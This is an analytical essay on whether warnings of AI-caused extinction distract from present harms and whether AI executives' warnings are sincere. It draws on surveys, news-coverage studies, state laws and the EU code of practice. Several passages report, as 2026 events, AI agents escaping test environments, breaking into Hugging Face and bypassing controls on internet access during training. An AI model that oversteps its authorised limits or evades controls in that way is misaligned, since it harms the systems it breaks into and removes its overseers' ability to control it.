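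In his account, AI executives achieved the same delay by the opposite method. Early in 2023 politicians were discussing discrimination, polluted information and deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings), and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. By directing attention to the end of civilisation, the executives made present harms look small and suggested that only the makers of AI could control it. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement, and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up.

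Kayser-Bril himself calls this strategy "radically new", and that difference seriously weakens the comparison. Tobacco companies denied that their product was dangerous, so smokers who believed them kept smoking and legislators who believed them saw nothing to regulate. Even the nuclear industry, as Kayser-Bril points out, always played down the risk of catastrophe. Legislators who believe an AI executive's warning, by contrast, have more reason to regulate. The warning helps his company only if they then choose rules that cost it less than the ones they would otherwise have written.

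Historians know what the cigarette makers were planning because lawsuits forced the industry to release internal documents. Kayser-Bril has no comparable documents from the AI industry. He imagines a secret meeting in the spring of 2023, but thinks it more likely that executives saw how well the story worked.

Kayser-Bril's evidence that the distraction worked is also weak. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, after von der Leyen's speech, limits biometric surveillance and requires checks for bias in hiring software. Kayser-Bril says she pushed to weaken the act "a few months later", but the Commission didn't propose delaying the hiring-software duties until November 2025, and its stated reason was that the technical standards, guidance and national authorities weren't ready. He also says that Elon Musk promoted the hyperloop, an imaginary transport system of capsules in tubes, to stop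 California's high-speed railway. Whatever Musk intended, California began building the railway in 2015.

Kayser-Bril reports that technology companies also still use the tobacco industry's old method of casting doubt on evidence of harm. At a trial in March 2026, experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame their products for addiction. Companies sued over harms that have already happened evidently find this more useful than predicting catastrophe.

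### An experiment with frightening headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested whether extinction warnings make people less concerned about present harms. The experiments ran in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, recruited the participants through the survey company Prolific and balanced the samples for gender and political ideology.

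Each participant belonged to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read five about its immediate dangers, and a third read five about its benefits. The control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone between newspapers wouldn't affect the results.

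Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely each was within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened. The immediate harms included bias, misinformation and job losses. If extinction warnings distract people from these harms, the group that read the warnings should have rated them lower than the control group.

| Effect of the extinction headlines on ratings of | Scale | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
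|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | not measured | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | not measured | +0.12 (could be chance) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | not measured | +0.36 (could be chance) | +0.07 (could be chance) |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | not measured | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (could be chance) |

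The headlines made people take existential threats a little more seriously, and mostly left their concern about immediate harms unchanged or slightly higher. In the third experiment, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

The second experiment found some evidence of distraction. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they corrected for the differences that so many tests would produce by chance. After the correction, the fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third experiment, which was larger and asked each participant to rate every harm instead of one chosen at random, found no fall. Its published figures imply a margin of error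 of roughly 0.3 points either way, so a small fall remains possible, but one as large as 0.42 looks unlikely.

The paper's title is therefore a little too firm. The numbers support the weaker claim in its text, that the authors found no consistent evidence of distraction.

The design also made it easy for participants to worry about everything. Someone could rate both extinction and bias nine out of ten, whereas Calo's argument concerns choices where issues compete for a limited resource, such as a committee's time. Participants read five headlines once, in 2024. The public has since had years of warnings and, in 2026, news of AI agents that escaped their test environment. There seems to be no independent replication.

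Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and communications organisations, concluded that messages about existential risk had not produced sustained mobilisation, partly because people are reluctant to think about death. Concern rose more when messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health. If this is right, present harms attract more public attention than extinction does, and safety advocates have a practical reason to talk about them.

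But a newspaper editor or a committee chairman may choose differently from a survey participant. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals, but regards the effects of distraction on institutions, funding and regulators as unsettled. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can leave documented social and environmental harms in a "visibility gap".

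### What newspapers cover

News coverage offers some evidence about institutions. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that mentioned negative effects of AI. The articles appeared between January 2022 and October 2024, a period that includes both the pause letter and the extinction statement.

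About half the articles (50.6%) discussed what the researchers called societal risks, mainly economic damage and deception. About a third (32.9%) covered legal and rights issues, such as privacy and discrimination. Existential risks appeared in 7.2%. Right-leaning outlets mentioned them somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% versus 6.8%).

These figures are approximate, though no plausible correction would raise the 7% to a majority. The researchers used a language model, GPT-4o, to sort the articles, and when they checked a sample, about 15% of the items were in a plainly wrong category. They also couldn't collect most of the articles they had found, often because of paywalls, so the sample may under-represent newspapers that charge readers.

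Critics have a better case that warnings of extinction distract from energy and water use than that they distract from discrimination. Environmental harm appeared in 1.9% of the articles, about a quarter as many as mentioned extinction. This doesn't show that coverage of extinction displaced coverage of environmental harm. To test that, researchers would have to compare similar newspapers that gave extinction different amounts of space, or follow the same newspapers over time.

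They would also need to compare the number of articles, not just percentages. Suppose a newspaper published 100 articles on AI's harms in one year, all about present harms, and 1,000 in a year after ChatGPT appeared, 70 of them about extinction. Present harms would have fallen from 100% of the coverage to 93%, but the number of articles about them would have risen from 100 to 930.

### What legislators discuss

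American state governments have given extinction very little attention. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) examines the reports of all 18 state committees that had published findings on AI. Discrimination appeared in 61% of the reports, and rising inequality and declining job quality in 44%. Only 16% mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, and none discussed AI that pursues goals of its own.

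The committees did neglect present harms, but if anything distracted them, it was optimism about AI rather than warnings of extinction. They discussed benefits in more depth than risks, and mentioned no risks when they wrote about agriculture. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside contributors came from industry.

State laws show a similar pattern. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counted 144 new AI laws in 2025, 67 of them on deepfakes. In 2026, legislators introduced more than 100 bills on companion chatbots, which people use as friends or partners, and fourteen states passed such laws, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where state AI legislation stands half way into 2026* (2026). A few states also passed laws on frontier models, but Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) found that chatbot laws far outnumbered every other kind.

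A critic can reply that many of these laws demand little of AI companies. A deepfake law usually punishes whoever makes or spreads the fake, and only 28 of the 144 laws from 2025 placed specific duties on private companies that develop or use AI. This supports the complaint that companies escape responsibility, but it gives no reason to blame talk of extinction, which hardly appears in the states' own reports.

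Members of national parliaments also talk about present concerns, at least when the subject is work. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of 33 parliaments, found that job losses and insecure incomes made up 53.1% of what members said about AI's threats to work. When members discussed regulation, they talked most about protecting copyright, creative work and the media. However, because the study covered only debates about work, it was unlikely to find much about extinction.

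Warnings of extinction have had more influence on senior politicians and donors than warnings of present harms. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophy paper that criticises one of the main arguments for existential risk, cites the summit that Rishi Sunak called in 2023, California's SB 1047, and more than $600 million that went to the Future of Life Institute. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the institute that money in 2021. DAIR and similar groups have never had sums like that. But the donation would count as a distraction in Calo's sense only if Buterin would otherwise have paid for research on bias or labour conditions, which nobody has shown.

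Executives can also weaken legislators' resolve without warning them of extinction. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examined US Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, where industry witnesses often described the technology as unstoppable. William Dally of Nvidia told senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". The paper argues that senators who accept this view stop treating the problems AI causes as theirs to solve.

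Some people who fear catastrophe make the opposite complaint. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law paper, objects that existing rules address privacy, discrimination and consumer safety piecemeal and don't address the existential threat.

### Rules that serve both purposes

Safety advocates usually reply that people can worry about both extinction and present harms, and that the same rules often help with both. For example, requiring a company to disclose how it trained a model helps people looking for bias as well as people looking for dangerous abilities. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on LessWrong, relies on Hoes and Gilardi's experiment to dismiss the distraction claim as simply untrue, which goes well beyond what they tested.

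Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, give the fullest academic reply. They divide the argument into four claims about talk of existential risk: that it increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy, allows companies to steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to focus their proposals there too. They find little evidence for any of these. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and executives in other industries have dominated policy debates while playing risks down. Governor Newsom signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk. They add that using extinction as a diversion would be risky for a company, because frightened politicians might regulate its current products too.

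Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so he has a stake in the answer. The paper nonetheless concedes that some trade-offs are real. Someone worried about bias might want developers to remove prejudice from training data, while someone worried about extinction might think this does nothing to make a powerful system controllable. A regulator with few inspectors would have to decide which work to check.

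### The European code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the best documented case in which concerns about extinction and present harms competed directly. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess "systemic risks", which include serious damage to fundamental rights. The voluntary code tells developers how to comply, so it matters a great deal which risks its drafters made compulsory to assess.

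The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, objected that the first draft of the General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over documented risks to rights (CDT, 2024). The third draft, in March 2025, went further. Earlier drafts also had a second category of risks, but the third changed its label from "additional" to "optional", according to Tech Policy Press' *Human rights are universal, not optional*. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) pointed out that the optional category included discrimination and loss of privacy.

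Civil society groups warned in a joint letter published by CDT (2025) that this would mean outside assessors examined only the risks a developer had chosen to identify. A developer could also have refused to tell the European firms that built on its models about any optional risk it hadn't selected.

According to Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's general purpose AI code*, the drafters thought a developer cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model, so the firm that uses it for a particular task should answer for violations of rights. Their reason had nothing to do with extinction. The argument makes sense when a bank misuses a sound model to judge loans, but it makes less sense if the model was already biased when the bank bought it, because every other buyer then gets the same bias.

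The final version of the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* was a compromise. It requires signatories to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also expects them to look for others, including risks to fundamental rights. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act, welcomed the provisions on rights, but he and several colleagues accused the Commission of allowing last-minute cuts to public transparency, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*.

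Critics can fairly say that the code's compulsory list includes loss of control, a speculative danger, and omits discrimination, which people already suffer. But the drafters had not forgotten discrimination, since campaigners kept reminding them of it; they were deciding how much work to demand of developers. They could have put both risks on the list, and removing loss of control would not have added discrimination.

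## Do the people who warn mean it?

A warning can distract legislators even if the person who gives it is honest. But the claim that AI executives warn in order to profit is harder to believe if they feared AI before they had any to sell. Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten in October 2026 that several of them did. He added that experts who have no company of their own are just as worried, and that a corporate plot to frighten the public would be "incredibly dumb". Other defenders point out that many technology executives play down the danger, and that some people have given up money to speak about it.

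David Krueger, an AI researcher, made a similar case to a Canadian parliamentary committee. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he called the claim that the warnings are a corporate publicity stunt "demonstrably false", because people had worried about extinction long before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. On his account, people in the industry can be frightened of AI and still want to profit from it. He thought executives might sometimes exaggerate to promote a product, and he listed a desire "to make tons of money" among the industry's reasons for building AI.

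### What the founders said before they had companies

The earliest evidence is a 62-page record, cited by Alexander, of an October 2013 debate in which Dario Amodei, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others discussed what to do about the danger of superintelligence. Amodei didn't work in the technology industry then. OpenAI was founded two years later, and Anthropic eight years later.

By 2017 Amodei worked at OpenAI on a safety team of two, with Paul Christiano, and a third person was about to join. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that July that he feared an arms race in which laboratories would neglect safety. The same year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed to OpenAI's executives that laboratories form a coalition to avoid such a race. Hedley later told the New Yorker that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we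 win?" The private meetings in which Amodei and Hedley pressed the point are better evidence of Amodei's sincerity than the podcast, because there were no customers there to impress. Brockman's response is also evidence that the people who ran OpenAI did not all share Amodei's fear.

Elon Musk said in 2014 that with AI "we are summoning the demon", and called it our biggest existential threat. He had invested in DeepMind and another AI company, Vicarious, so Alexander isn't quite right to say that Musk had no business ventures in AI at the time. But Musk told CNBC that he had invested to keep an eye on the technology, not for the return. He didn't run an AI company, and after attending the first big conference on AI safety, in Puerto Rico, he agreed to give the cause $10 million.

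Sam Altman's February 2015 warning also came before he had an AI company. That June he predicted that AI would most likely end the world, but that in the meantime "there will be great companies". Some people call this a joke. Alexander thinks it was the only time Altman has been completely honest.

Altman's early statements are weaker evidence than Amodei's, because they soon became useful to him. In May 2015 he emailed Musk to suggest that if nobody could stop AI, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. Musk then became OpenAI's most prominent early donor. The email came out through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which Musk alleges that Altman exploited his fear of AI to win his support. If Musk is right, Altman used that fear to raise money before OpenAI had a product. But someone who sincerely feared a Google monopoly on superintelligence could have written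 the same email.

The early statements show that these men were afraid before they had companies, but not why they still talk about their fear. They could be sincere and also profit from their warnings, like a woman who gave up meat at fifteen, opens a vegetarian restaurant at forty, and earns money by printing her beliefs about animals on the menu.

### Experts without a company

Alexander's best-known independent witnesses are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and he says neither was affiliated with a major AI company. This is true of Hinton only after 2023, when he resigned from Google to speak more freely. He was 75 by then, so he gave up less of a career than a younger man would have. Bengio has spent his career mainly at a university. In March 2026 he told Canada's House of Commons that AI models capable of evading human control were "on the horizon", according to International Business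 Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun, who isn't worried. Three men are too few to represent a profession, so Alexander relies mainly on a survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley.

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For the latest round, in December 2024, it wrote to 19,874 people who had published in six leading conferences and journals the year before. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results, reports that 2,052 replied, or about 10%. AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake.

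On the main question about catastrophe, respondents gave a median probability of 10% and a mean of 18.3% that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported a median of 5% for the same question in the 2023 round. AI Impacts also asked two variants of the question. Across all three versions in 2024, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

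The wording covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose power, so the 10% is not an estimate of the chance that everyone dies. AI Impacts thinks its sample contains too few people from frontier developers, who now publish less in these conferences and journals. This supports Alexander's argument, because company staff are then unlikely to have produced the result.

### Who answers such a survey

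Nine out of ten people AI Impacts invited to take the survey did not respond. About 760 respondents, under 4% of those invited, gave a probability of at least 10%. The results represent researchers in general only if the people who replied resemble the people who didn't.

Self-selection can make a large difference. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when organisers put nearly the same question to the audience before an event on AI risk at Harvard, the median answer was around 50%. That is ten times the figure from the 2023 survey of researchers, though the organisers had also changed the wording slightly and had people choose from ranges instead of writing in an answer.

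Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, gives several reasons to think it doesn't suffer much from this problem. She explains in *FAQ* that the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and that AI Impacts paid people to take part. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit in disgust at the questions about extinction. Her best evidence comes from respondents who said they had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate was also 5%, and people who have thought so little about a subject don't answer a survey because they are obsessed with it.

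This is a good answer to the suspicion that activists produced the result. It also means that many respondents gave a probability for the end of humanity after hardly thinking about it. Grace agrees that nobody should treat the numbers as reliable forecasts. She thinks they matter because people used to say that nobody working in AI worries about extinction. Her analysis covers the 2023 survey, which 15% of those invited took, so it may not fully apply to the 2024 round.

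Some researchers object to the survey's questions. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and later regretted it. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that the survey emphasised "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying how it would happen. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich liked some of the questions but thought the survey concentrated on how much to worry, and that a careful analysis of particular risks would be more useful.

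The answers depend heavily on wording. Respondents in 2024 thought there was an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, the even-chance date was 2098. The definitions differ a little, but that doesn't obviously explain a gap of 56 years. Such answers may show that researchers take a danger seriously, but they can't show whether its probability is 5% or 10%.

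### What worries researchers most

A survey that Nature reported in April 2026 seems to contradict AI Impacts. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to name, in their own words, their single biggest worry about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. More people named malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) or the effect on jobs (7.1%). Separately, 87% said that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

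O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London deliberately avoided asking for probabilities. They think AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and they note that the organisation focuses on existential risk. But their own survey had a lower response rate than AI Impacts' survey. They wrote to 99,516 researchers and analysed 4,260 responses, about 4%. Their reported response rate of 7.6% includes everyone who started the survey.

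Both results could be accurate. A researcher might put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still worry most about misinformation, because she sees it every day. Even so, it would be odd to expect a one-in-ten chance of losing humanity's future and worry more about something else. Many of the people who told AI Impacts 10% probably don't live with that fear as Jacob Coxon or Evan Hubinger seem to. A sudden change of mood is unlikely to explain the difference between the surveys, because O'Donovan and colleagues ran theirs in the summer of 2024, only about six months before AI Impacts ran its own.

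Alexander claims that people at AI companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than people outside. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) suggests that this is too simple. It reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, 20 of whom considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. But the academics were more sceptical than the companies' researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. Company staff may know more about what is coming, or they may have joined because they already expected it.

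The surveys therefore support a weaker claim than Alexander's. Many researchers with nothing to sell take the possibility of catastrophe seriously when asked, though few consider it their main concern.

### The executives who play it down

If warnings of extinction were good for business, we would expect the largest companies to give them. At the end of 2024, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, but Musk, who runs Tesla, was the only one of their leaders who said outright that AI posed an existential threat. Others had dismissed the idea.

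| Executive | Company's interest in AI | Remark |
|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Cloud computing, stake in OpenAI | Told Wired in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AI that matches people at everything |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Advertising, its own models | Called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016 |
| Jeff Bezos, Amazon | Cloud computing, stake in Anthropic | Called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018, and gave a similar view in 2023 |
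| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Chips | Compared AI to a microwave oven in the New Yorker in 2023 |

According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg invited Musk to meet him in 2014, hoping to persuade him to tone down his warnings about AI, because Zuckerberg didn't want legislators to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world with it. So at least one executive privately expected talk of extinction to be bad for business.

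There were exceptions. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, signed the extinction statement of May 2023. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the CBS programme 60 Minutes that the downside of AI was that humanity might lose control of it.

Defenders sometimes mistakenly include xAI among the developers that don't warn, though its owner, Musk, does. Meta is no longer a clear example either. In July 2026 the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), who included 1,171 employees of frontier developers, warned of a real risk that AI would improve faster than people could understand or control. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing that improvement. Zuckerberg did not sign, but according to Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data*, Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, did.

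A critic can explain why some executives warn of catastrophe and others don't by looking at how their companies make money. OpenAI and Anthropic needed investors to believe that a company with enormous losses would one day own the most important technology in history. Microsoft and Amazon already had profits and wanted cautious corporate customers to feel safe. Nvidia sells chips to everyone, so any limit on computing would reduce its sales. On this theory, talk of extinction benefits only young companies that raise money on what they might become.

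The best way to test that theory is to look at young AI developers that don't warn of catastrophe. Mistral, a French company, has raised billions of euros while its leaders dismissed the fear of extinction. OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised far more, but their models are also stronger, so the comparison shows little. The theory also doesn't easily explain why Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay about how much AI could improve the world, in October 2024, when Anthropic was raising money.

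### Altman's changing tone

Altman's public statements became more cheerful as OpenAI grew. In May 2023 he signed the extinction statement. That November he told an interviewer that he didn't think everyone would go extinct and that the world was heading for its best future ever. In his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, the only danger he specified was disruption of the labour market. He later told Fox News that society already knew how to deal with tools smarter than any one person.

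He may have changed his mind. ChatGPT mostly did what its users asked, which might have reassured someone who expected a disobedient machine. But his tone also changed as OpenAI came to deal with customers, investors and regulators, all of whom might dislike hearing that its product could end the world.

If he was tailoring his words to his audience, his early warnings to Musk also deserve less trust. But he softened his public statements just when OpenAI had the most to sell. If the warnings were a sales pitch, they either weren't very effective or worked only on the donors and engineers a new laboratory needs.

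His tone has since changed again. In September 2026 he told staff that he was open to slowing development, according to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr. By then OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which gave him both new evidence of danger and a new public relations problem.

Coxon's testimony supports the view that executives say less than they believe. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced posts in which he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press but express fear in private. He had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and he wrote that people at Anthropic understood the stakes, whereas many at OpenAI had not "deeply internalized" them. Outsiders can't check what he heard, but he had left both companies and had no obvious reason to flatter their leaders.

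### What the warnings have cost

People can give warnings they don't mean, so defenders also look for costly signals, meaning sacrifices that an insincere person would be unlikely to make. The clearest example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although Alexander says this could have cost him $2 million in shares. OpenAI later dropped the condition, but Kokotajlo didn't know it would when he refused.

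Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in equity by leaving Anthropic. Alex Turner left Google DeepMind in June 2026 and later said many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone. Jonathan Richard Schwarz, another former DeepMind researcher, said he had turned down offers from other AI companies, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. These people may have gained attention or a sense of importance, but few frauds would give up so much for that.

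But the sacrifices are evidence only about the people who made them. Kokotajlo's refusal shows that he was afraid, but it is little evidence about Altman, whose company asked for the promise. Executives have mostly become richer while giving their warnings, so to judge them by this standard we have to find something their companies gave up.

OpenAI gave up some development time and a planned release in 2026. In August it announced that it had paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks. In September one of its agents bypassed the controls on its internet access during training, and OpenAI said it would pause most other work that let its most capable models use tools. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

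These decisions must have cost money, since rivals could keep training in the meantime. They are good evidence that OpenAI believed its agents were hard to control, but much weaker evidence that its leaders feared extinction. Even a company that cared only about profit would hesitate to sell software that might break into its customers' computers. Between the pauses, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

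The companies also pay for safety research, which some defenders treat as another costly signal. But safety research can improve the product. OpenAI made ChatGPT useful partly by training it on people's ratings of its answers, a method that Christiano and other safety researchers had helped develop. A company might pay for that work without believing in any catastrophe.

Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks the companies could send a much stronger signal. He puts the chance of human extinction at about one in two. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that he told Reuters that companies exaggerate how far the race is a coordination problem, and that they could simply stop on their own. An executive who expects a rival to carry on regardless may think that stopping would achieve nothing.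 That belief most needs outside scrutiny because it also lets him keep his company.

### Honest people in useful jobs

A critic can accept all this evidence of sincerity and still argue that the warnings benefit the companies, whatever the speakers intend. Nobody has to lie, because investors and employers can choose people who already hold a useful belief.

Suppose 100 capable engineers want to start AI companies. Ten sincerely believe that AI will soon either save or destroy the world, and the other ninety expect it to become a useful office tool. If investors fund the five most exciting proposals, most of the money may go to the ten. The heads of the new companies will then have far more extreme views than engineers in general, though none of them will be lying about what they believe.

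Noam Chomsky made this kind of argument about journalists in 1996. When the BBC's Andrew Marr asked how Chomsky could know that Marr was censoring himself, Chomsky replied that he was sure Marr believed everything he said, but that Marr wouldn't have had his job if he believed something different. Prospect similarly suggests that the AI industry cultivated a myth of its own genius so successfully that its leaders now seem to believe it.

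Some insiders see the problem themselves. Palisade Research, a non-profit, has published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania reports that when the conversation turned to marketing, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her. Her colleague Neel Nanda, who puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, said he would leave if he didn't think his work reduced that chance.

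Nanda's answer suggests a second selection effect. People who conclude that working at a laboratory makes the danger worse tend to leave, as Coxon did. Most of those who stay believe that careful people can do good from the inside. An executive who wants to justify building the technology will therefore find plenty of frightened, honest employees who agree with him. Palisade's interviews can't show how common these views are, because it approached people through its own contacts and most willing participants had something to say.

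In the AI Impacts survey, half of the respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something comparable. The respondents included academics, whom investors didn't choose. Selection therefore doesn't explain why people outside the AI companies take the risk seriously, though it may explain why people inside them expect disaster sooner or talk about it more.

### Sincere but wrong

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called part of the 2023 pause letter criti-hype. In an October 2026 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argued that the warnings are "sincere but simply wrong and counterproductive to AI safety". They think both sides overlook this obvious possibility and have come to assume that anyone raising the alarm is a genius, disagreeing only about whether the genius is benevolent or evil.

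They agree with the people they criticise that governments spend far too little on preparing for catastrophes. They also say that Amodei's fear of a swarm of agents taking over the internet is "not obviously outside the realm of possibility", though they find his wording somewhat hyperbolic. Narayanan had been teaching his students about cascading failures that could bring down most of the internet since before AI was a factor.

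Narayanan and Kapoor's disagreement is about what kind of danger AI is. They think it amplifies weaknesses that societies already have, but they reject the claim that such risks extend to human extinction. So if AI makes it easier to create a dangerous virus, an alignment researcher will want to change the AI, while Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen society's defences. Better vaccines and earlier detection would help against a virus whichever model its makers had used, and even if they had used none.

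They also think talk of extinction crowds out more solid concerns in the news. The attacks by AI agents in the summer of 2026 produced a few headlines, while Coxon's resignation attracted far more attention. They don't believe the safety community coordinated its response to Coxon, although the response was so unanimous that many people thought it had. Safety researchers were already frustrated that the attacks had made little impression, and seized on an event that journalists would cover.

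Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish concern about an issue from its salience, which is how high people rank it among other issues. In Gallup polls, about 0.5% of Americans name AI or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. Yet when the polling firm Data for Progress asked likely voters about a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, 68% supported it, as Common Dreams reported. People readily express concern about AI when a pollster brings it up, but they rarely name it unprompted.

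Their claim that the warnings are counterproductive is harder to establish than their claim that the warnings are sincere. By their own account, the public had shown little concern about the agents' attacks weeks before Coxon posted, so he can't have caused that indifference. His posts might later have drawn attention away from computer security, but might also have led people to read about the attacks for the first time.

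Narayanan and Kapoor use the history of pandemics to show how badly governments prepare, but that history also raises doubts about whether calmer warnings lead governments to act. In 2019 an expert panel estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries $1 to $2 per person a year. At least eleven high-level panels and commissions have made specific recommendations since the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Governments never carried out most of those recommendations, and even after Covid they paid for only a fraction of what was needed.

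## Criticism from inside the safety community

Narayanan and Kapoor think the warnings do harm because they are mistaken. Some safety advocates have a more serious complaint. They think the warnings are correct, and that people who believed them helped create the companies they now fear. Those believers found investors for the companies, gave them money, went to work for them and vouched for their good intentions.

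Critics inside the safety community think AI really may escape human control, whereas people who call a warning criti-hype think it exaggerates what AI can do. These critics also think companies profit from warning of the danger, because donors and idealistic engineers will back a careful developer to forestall a careless one. Richard Seymour describes much the same mechanism but thinks the fear is false. For someone who thinks the fear is justified, the mechanism is a reason to stop helping the companies but no reason to discount the warnings.

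### Yudkowsky's part in DeepMind and OpenAI

When DeepMind's founders were looking for money in 2010, few investors would consider a company that hoped to match human intelligence. Peter Thiel, already a donor to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, was one who would. *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) credits Yudkowsky with shaping Thiel's early AI investments and helping to connect him with DeepMind. Yudkowsky had also inspired one of DeepMind's founders.

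Yudkowsky wants everyone to stop building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind get funding, and been "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI, a phrase Alton also quotes in *The end is nigh*. Altman added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

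The part about DeepMind's funding is well supported, but Altman's remark about OpenAI is harder to interpret. Yudkowsky says he told Altman and Musk that founding OpenAI seemed foolish. He could still have been critical to the decision, because people who accept that superintelligence would be very powerful may conclude that they had better build it themselves. Altman also had a motive to credit Yudkowsky, since doing so made his fiercest critic look like one of OpenAI's founders. Hagey's account also gives weight to Altman's conversations with Thiel about how fast DeepMind was progressing as an influence on the decision.

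### Open Philanthropy's seat on the board

In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other member would oversee work on safety and governance. *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains that Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership, not from what OpenAI did with the money. OpenAI had originally asked for funds for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed the larger arrangement.

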